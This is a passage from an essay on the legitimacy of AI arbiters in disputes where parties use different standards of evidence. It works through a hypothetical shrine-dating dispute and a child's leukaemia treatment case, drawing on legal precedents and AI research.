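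But the first community's scholars could also all agree that a claim is admissible only if scholars of the scripture accept it, and their principle would pass its own test too. As with Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge against itself, passing the test does not show which principle is correct. Estlund concludes that defenders of public justification have to assert that their principle is true, though he thinks they can leave other doctrines to the test of acceptability.

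Bajaj instead argues that the principle need not be one of the reasons for the laws that satisfy it, and so need not pass the test those reasons face. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* argues that a state can respect citizens' beliefs and values without deferring to their beliefs about legitimacy.

All these replies still require their defenders to assert something against people who reject it. This objection isn't decisive, because every rival view has the same problem. Someone who says that the true religion should rule, or that the experts should, also has to assert a principle that others reject.

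The board can still give many believers a reason of their own to accept the principle. A member of the first community would not want the second to take her shrine on the authority of its own revelation. If she objects that the second community has given her no reason to believe in that revelation, she is relying on something close to public justification. To reject the principle consistently, she would have to think that only true revelations may support coercion. A sincere follower of another revelation would then not have to recognise her complaint. Lynch's choice of methods for an unknown society appeals to a similar concern about how other people might use their power.

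### What changes when the arbiter is an AI

Theories of legitimacy mostly concern states and officials. An AI arbiter differs from a human official in ways that make its position weaker, even if it is just as accurate.

One model may apply the same standard to very many people. Suppose 1,000 communities have disputes that depend on oral tradition, and each goes to a different human arbiter with an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly dismissing such evidence. About 100 communities would suffer the mistake. If all 1,000 go to a single model with a 10 per cent chance of having this fault, the expected number is also 100, but the actual number will be either none or all 1,000. If the model has the fault, no community could point to a similar dispute that another arbiter had decided differently, so the fault would also be harder to notice.

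Private companies set the model's standard. When people ask a chatbot about the shrine out of curiosity, the company coerces nobody, so most versions of public justification do not apply. According to the encyclopedia, Gaus extends the requirement to moral demands that carry no force, and other philosophers extend it to coercion by social structures. But the board does use force, and relying on a company's product does not release it from its duty of public justification. Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that scientific advisers to policy makers must also follow public reason, because scientific work cannot avoid value judgements. An AI that decides how many charcoal samples are enough also decides how much risk of wrongly losing a shrine is tolerable. Its developer has therefore influenced a public decision, although neither community chose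 the developer.

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue more broadly that it is not enough to align AI with its users' intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless, because neither approach justifies the system's conduct to the people it affects. They want developers to align AI with principles that come from fair processes. They are concerned mainly with values, but if Bellolio is right about factual claims, the same demand covers rules of evidence. A fair process would not guarantee a good rule, however, since representatives of many religions might agree on a compromise that dated walls inaccurately.

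Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who use computational systems to exercise power must be able to explain their decisions to the political community, because its members otherwise can't tell whether the power is legitimate. The board would therefore owe an explanation to everyone in the valley, not only to the side that lost. "The AI found that the wall is 700 years old" would not be enough, because it leaves out which evidence the AI excluded and who decided that it should.

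People also need a way to challenge the finding. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set three conditions for justified reliance on an AI's answer. The system must communicate the limits of its competence, let users inspect and contest the basis of the answer, and treat them as people with knowledge of their own. A list of citations does not meet the second condition if users cannot tell whether a source supports the claim or get a mistake corrected. The third condition would require the AI to examine the scholars' chain of transmitters seriously, but not to accept revelation.

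Karnatak and colleagues' conditions concern when a user may rely on an AI's answer. An AI could satisfy them and still have no right to rule on a dispute, because they do not give anyone the right to impose an answer on a person who has refused to rely on it. That person may also have few alternatives. If the arbiter were human, she could ask for a different one, but a different AI model may well apply the same standard.

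Finally, the AI does not belong to the community it judges. Jurors live under the laws they apply, and any of them could one day be a defendant. Rawls's reasonable citizens propose fair terms and also abide by those that others propose. An AI has no shrine to lose and will never have to live with a ruling it thinks mistaken. That may make it more impartial than a villager, but it cannot assure the first community that it would accept the same treatment. Board members can give that assurance if they live under the same heritage law. They would also have to understand the AI's reasons well enough to defend or reject them, because if they adopted every date it produced, the first community would have nobody to whom it could usefully object.

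## Ways an AI could arbitrate between parties with different standards

The heritage board's members can answer for a ruling in a way that an AI cannot, but they must still decide what to ask of the AI. Suppose the first community now holds the shrine. Given the same charcoal and scripture, the AI could give a date and the standard behind it, state what follows from each community's rules, reason only from premises both communities accept, apply rules the communities have chosen, or decline to rule on the disputed point.

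Each of these arrangements is open to criticism. If the AI says only what follows from a given set of rules, somebody still has to decide which rules apply. Giving each community its own answer can trap members who disagree with their leaders. If the AI declines to rule, the community that holds the shrine keeps it.

### A plain finding with its standard disclosed

The AI could report:

> The oldest wall is about 700 years old, based on charcoal in its mortar. This finding treats the scripture as a historical document and gives no weight to the belief that God revealed it.

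The last sentence lets members of the first community tell whether the AI weighed revelation and found it weak or never considered it, so they know whether to challenge the laboratory's work or the AI's standard. Everyone in the valley gets the same answer, and the board gets a date it can use. But disclosing a standard does not justify it, and a believer may feel that the AI has only admitted the fault she complained about.

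The board could have two AI agents, one for each side, debate before a neutral judge, but it would still be difficult to avoid choosing a standard. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system that shows why. Each debating agent reasons from one of twelve epistemologies, such as empiricism or supernaturalism, and writes its thesis with the claims, evidence and assumptions behind it. The agents challenge one another's claims, and a separate AI adjudicator that does not know their epistemologies decides each exchange. An agent that fails to defend a claim has to weaken its position.

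The adjudicator follows one fixed standard. It gives each side a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics, and combines them as

score = *w*ₗ × logic + *w*ₑ × ethics,

where the two weights add up to 1. A side wins if its combined score is higher by at least a set margin. Suppose a challenger scores 0.9 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, while the defender scores 0.4 and 0.7. If only logic counts, the challenger wins by 0.9 to 0.4. With equal weights, the challenger still wins, by 0.70 to 0.55. If only ethics counts, the defender wins by 0.7 to 0.5, although neither side has changed a word of its argument.

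Giovannelli and Kent found the same pattern when an empiricist and a supernaturalist debated whether free will exists. They ran ten five-round debates for each adjudicator setting. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator used logic alone or balanced logic with ethics, because the supernaturalist could not adequately answer challenges about what would prove its claims false. When the adjudicator used ethics alone, the supernaturalist did better, using similar arguments.

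The results may not carry over to a dispute about the age of a wall, because the agents debated whether people have free will, which no measurement can settle, and all of them ran on o4-mini, a small model from 2025. An adjudicator that considers only ethics is also not judging evidence. But the experiment does show that a board using a debate still has to choose the judge's standard. Adding a third agent, a phenomenologist, made the agents' final positions vary less from one debate to the next, which would not help a party who objected to the judge.

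### A conditional finding

The AI could instead report what follows from each set of norms:

> The wall is about 700 years old by the norms of archaeology and 1,200 years old by those of the first community, which accepts the scripture as God's word.

Razeghi (2026) proposes in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* that an AI system that interprets scripture should first declare which denomination, commentaries and view of the text it relies on. The user could then ask for a different reading, such as another denomination's, and compare the two side by side. Users should also be able to dispute the system's declared choices with identifiable people who are responsible for them. This approach suits someone who wants to know what a tradition teaches. Razeghi offers these ideas as design principles and does not test them in an experiment.

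A person studying a verse can accept two readings, but the board cannot award the shrine to both communities as its builder. The law gives the site to whoever built it but does not specify whose norms should be used to determine who that was. If the board asked the AI which norms to use, the AI could give another conditional answer, which would not help the board decide. Once the board chooses the norms, it has made an unconditional finding. The conditional answer is still useful as a preliminary step because it separates what the AI worked out from what the board has to decide.

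American courts have sometimes filled this gap by deferring to a religious authority. Church Law & Tax's *Church Property Disputes* traces the practice to *Watson v. Jones* (1871), which concerned a Presbyterian congregation in Louisville that had split over slavery. The Supreme Court accepted the decision of the denomination's highest body about which faction was the true congregation. The Pew Research Center explains that in a 1976 case about the removal of a Serbian Orthodox bishop, the Court held that civil courts may not even ask whether the church body that removed him acted arbitrarily. Such deference works best when both sides once belonged to the same church and accepted its authorities, but the shrine's two communities have no authority in common.

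Deference can also be hard on dissenters. Suppose a woman born into the first community no longer believes the scripture, and her right to farm a field depends on the age of the shrine. If the AI applied that community's norms, it would tell her the wall is 1,200 years old, and she would lose her case because of a belief she does not hold. A community's rules of evidence may also favour some members over others. Traditional Jewish law generally bars women from serving as formal witnesses, and classical Islamic law gives a woman's testimony less weight than a man's in some financial matters, though tribunals today differ in how far they follow these rules.

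Razeghi recommends letting users switch traditions. This would help the farmer if she were only asking for information, but not if her opponent could switch too, because they would then need a rule to decide whose choice counted. Razeghi also wants a community's human authorities to remain responsible for which readings the system offers. Those authorities might leave out the reading a dissenter needs, although Razeghi considers a system corrupting if it makes alternatives hard to reach.

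### A finding from shared premises only

The AI could leave out every premise that either community rejects:

> Both communities accept laboratory measurements, tree-ring counts and ordinary methods of evaluating documents. On that evidence, the wall is about 700 years old. This finding does not establish whether the scripture is revealed.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Wolf* (1979) approved a similar method for disputes over church property. In 1973 the members of the Vineville Presbyterian Church in Macon, Georgia, voted 164 to 94 to leave their denomination, and both factions claimed the building. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jones v. Wolf*, Georgia's courts applied "neutral principles of law", reading the deeds, the church's charter and similar documents as they would for any other organisation. They did not ask which faction was faithful to Presbyterian doctrine,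 and they found nothing in the documents that gave the denomination a claim to the property.

The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state may use this method instead of deferring to church authorities. It sent the case back because Georgia's courts had not explained why the majority faction represented the congregation. The justices added that if a court could interpret religious terms in a deed only by settling a religious controversy, it would have to accept the church's own answer on that point.

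The method succeeded partly because it changed the question. A judge can find out whose name is on a deed without contradicting anyone's theology. Under the heritage law, the board must decide who built the shrine, which is also stated in the scripture, so it cannot avoid the conflict this way. A legislature could avoid the conflict by awarding such sites according to title deeds or long possession, but that would be a different law and would probably favour the first community.

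A finding from shared premises also holds only if nothing the AI left out would change it, and a believer who ranks scripture above measurement thinks that something left out would do so. Justice Lewis Powell raised a related objection in his dissent in *Jones v. Wolf*, arguing that a court that restricts the evidence it considers may reach a result contrary to the arrangements a church's members have made.

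Even so, a member of the first community who trusts laboratories can accept this form without deciding what she thinks about revelation. Dissenters in either community get the same answer as everyone else. The AI would still have to check what the parties accept.

### Rules the parties choose

The communities could settle the standard themselves, ideally before anyone knew which of them it would favour:

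> Before the excavation, both communities agreed that charcoal from the original mortar would decide the date unless an inscription contradicted it. Excavators found no inscription. Under the agreed rule, the wall is about 700 years old.

English law gives parties wide freedom to choose the standards an arbitrator applies. Section 46 of the *Arbitration Act 1996* requires arbitrators to apply the law that the parties choose or, if the parties agree, "such other considerations as are agreed by them or determined by the tribunal". *Merkin and Flannery on the Arbitration Act 1996* notes that the section had no predecessor in English legislation. *The ACAS Arbitration Scheme (England and Wales) Order 2001* put section 46 to secular use in unfair dismissal disputes, where arbitrators considered general principles of fairness and good conduct at work instead of the usual legal tests.

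Section 46 concerns the rules that determine people's rights, but section 34 of the same Act is closer to the shrine dispute because it lets the parties agree how the arbitrator should handle and weigh evidence. Two communities could agree that an unbroken chain of transmitters outweighs charcoal. An AI could apply that rule honestly as long as it reported the result as what the rule required and not as its own estimate of the wall's age.

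Religious tribunals already work by consent. A beth din, or rabbinical court, can arbitrate a commercial dispute under Jewish law if both parties sign an agreement, and the Muslim Arbitration Tribunal in Britain offers a similar service under Islamic law. Civil courts will usually enforce such awards without judging whether the religious law is correct, because the parties chose it.

But there are limits when a case affects other people. In *Soleimany v Soleimany* (1998), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a beth din's award dividing the profits from smuggling carpets out of Iran. Under Jewish law the smuggling did not affect the claim, but the court would not help people profit from a crime.

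Courts are especially careful when arbitration involves children. In *AI v MT*, a 2013 English case named after the parties' initials, separating parents wanted a beth din to settle their arrangements, including those for their children. The judge allowed the process to go ahead but held that it could not bind the court, which later made its own order after considering the children's welfare. New Jersey's Supreme Court was more permissive in 2009, ruling that parents may arbitrate custody but that a court must review the award if there is evidence that it would harm the child. Ontario was stricter, and in 2006 denied legal force to family arbitrations conducted under anything other than Canadian law.

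The best-known AI arbitration service also relies on consent. The American Arbitration Association's page *AI Arbitrator* describes the service as open to two-party commercial and construction cases that can be decided on documents alone. The AI summarises each side's submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the AI then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then issues the final decision. The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft, so they cannot tell how far the human departed from them.

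The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both parties to consent to a preliminary decision by the AI. If the party responding to a claim refuses but has already agreed to arbitrate with the association, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The parties may also ask for a non-binding advisory award. A case with more than two parties may be removed from the system, so a shrine dispute could be excluded if pilgrims or a third community had to be heard.

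The American Arbitration Association launched its AI arbitrator for construction cases in November 2025, having trained it on past awards, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued an award by March 2026. The association has since reported that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less, but neither figure measures accuracy. Builders and their clients also tend to agree about what counts as evidence, so success with their disputes would be little evidence that the service could handle disputes over revelation. Humans also have to genuinely review the AI's work. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI.

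Consent is the best way to settle which rules govern, but it is hard to obtain. The first community already holds the shrine and has no reason to sign an agreement under which it might lose the site. If its leaders did sign, they would bind members who had no say, including the farmer who no longer believes the scripture. And once the charcoal has been dated, each side knows which rule would let it win.

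### Declining to rule on the disputed point

The AI could also refuse to choose between the standards:

> The parties disagree about whether revelation is evidence of when the wall was built. The AI therefore makes no finding about its age.

Courts often decline to decide religious questions. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors had charged leaders of the "I Am" movement with mail fraud, including the widow and son of its founder, Guy Ballard, who had claimed he could heal incurable diseases. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the trial judge told the jury to consider only whether the defendants sincerely believed what they said, not whether it was true. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this restriction. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," wrote Justice William O. Douglas. Courts still cite the rule, including in a 2025 appeal listed in Go Syfert's citation index.

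The rule allowed the jury to reach a verdict, because fraud depends on whether the accused was lying. Sincerity cannot decide the shrine case, because both communities are sincere and the wall's age does not depend on what either believes. Justice Robert Jackson doubted that the rule worked even for fraud, since jurors who find a claim unbelievable will struggle to accept that anyone believes it.

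Chief Justice Harlan Stone's dissent is more useful to the heritage board. Stone thought that if a defendant had claimed to shake hands with a long-dead saint in San Francisco on a particular day, prosecutors should be allowed to prove that he had never been to San Francisco. The jury would not have to decide whether saints appear to people. Similarly, the board can decide when masons mixed some mortar without deciding whether God speaks through scripture.

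If the AI declined to give any date, it would in effect award the shrine to the first community, which already holds it. Suppose there are 100 such disputes, and in 60 of them the community in possession built the site. The builders would hold 60 sites if the AI always declined, and 90 if it always ruled and was right 90 per cent of the time. A policy of declining would also reward anyone in possession for claiming that the disputed fact was a matter of revelation.

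The board could reduce this advantage by pairing the refusal with a rule about possession, such as shared access on alternate days or control by an independent trustee. Both communities might accept such a rule without agreeing on the date. But the board would then be making peace between them instead of applying the law that gives the site to its builders, and it would need authority to do that.

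### A ruling on the shrine

The table compares how the arrangements handle the three objections.

| Arrangement | Who decides which standard governs | What a dissenting member gets | Effect on possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finding | The board, by adopting the AI's standard | The same answer as everyone else | Follows the date |
| Conditional finding | Nobody, until the board chooses | Her community's answer, unless she can pick another | Stays as it is until the board chooses |
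| Shared premises | The parties for what they share, and the board for what it leaves out | The same answer as everyone else | Follows the date if the shared evidence is strong enough |
| Chosen rules | The parties | Whatever her leaders agreed to | The holder can refuse to agree |
| Declining to rule | Whoever sets the default | No finding to cite against her leaders | Stays with the holder |

The board does not have to use only one of these. It could build its case from shared premises, disclose the standard it uses for the rest, and decline to rule only on questions it does not need to answer:

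> The board finds that the oldest wall was built about 700 years ago. The board relied on charcoal from the original mortar and weighed this against the chain of transmitters, which it treated as historical testimony. It gave no separate weight to the scripture's religious authority, which the second community does not accept. It does not rule on whether the scripture is revealed. Either community may submit new samples, inscriptions or records within two years.

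This would be the most defensible ruling on the evidence described, unless the chain of transmitters is strong enough to outweigh the charcoal. It is not neutral, because the finding contradicts the scripture if the scripture is the word of God and means that the teacher built this wall. The first community could reconcile the two by concluding that a copyist made a mistake, or that the teacher built an earlier shrine on the same spot. Excavators could look for older foundations, and if they found any, the board would have to decide whether the law gives the site to the builders of the first shrine or the present one.

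The board can also limit the damage if it is wrong. During the two years, it could guarantee that the first community can worship at the site and prohibit major alterations to the building, so that a later ruling could restore the site largely unchanged.

### When the cost of error falls on a child

Suppose a four-year-old girl has leukaemia and seems well after her first month of chemotherapy. A healer tells her parents that God has revealed to him that she is cured, and they want to stop treatment. Her doctors believe the disease will almost certainly return without further treatment. A court asks an AI whether she is cured.

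The shrine's communities are arguing mostly about their own interests, and a board can give the building back. The girl, by contrast, has accepted neither the healer's revelation nor the doctors' statistics, and nobody can reverse her death. Her parents cannot choose the standard for her as they might choose an arbitrator for a business dispute. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court wrote that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. In 1968 the Court upheld a Washington law that let judges order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses.

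A conditional finding would help little, because the doctors must either give the next dose or withhold it. If the AI declined to rule, the parents' refusal would stand while the disease progressed. Shared premises may help, since the parents trusted blood tests when the doctors first diagnosed their daughter. A bone-marrow test can detect about one leukaemia cell in 10,000. If it found any, the parents would have reason, by their own standards, to doubt the healer. A clear result would not prove that she was cured, because smaller numbers of cells can survive undetected and multiply.

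The court does not even have to assume that the healer's word is worthless. Take some illustrative figures. If she still has leukaemia, she will die without further treatment, but has only a 10 per cent risk of dying with it. If she is cured, treatment exposes her to a needless 2 per cent risk of death. Let *p* be the probability that she is cured. Treatment gives her the better chance of survival if

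0.90 × (1 − *p*) > 0.02 × *p*,

which is true whenever *p* is below about 98 per cent. The court would have to be almost certain that the healer was right before stopping treatment became the safer choice. If treatment reduced her risk of dying from leukaemia by only 3 percentage points instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent. Courts also tend to give parents more say when a treatment offers little benefit or causes severe suffering.

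The AI should therefore tell the court plainly what it found, what standard of evidence it used, the probabilities, and how much they would have to change to alter the decision. The judge, who has a legal duty to protect the child's welfare, should make the order. The parents may object that the calculation leaves out the risk to their daughter's soul. The court cannot measure that risk, and ordering treatment overrides the parents' view of it, but if she survives, she can decide for herself whether she shares their faith.

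The case becomes harder as a child grows up. In 1990 an English judge ordered blood transfusions for a boy of 15 with leukaemia who, like his parents, was a Jehovah's Witness and did not want them. He refused further transfusions when he turned 18, and died. The boy had accepted one of the competing standards as his own, so a court in such a case has to find out his chances of survival, how well he understands what refusal would mean, and whether he is free to disagree with his parents.
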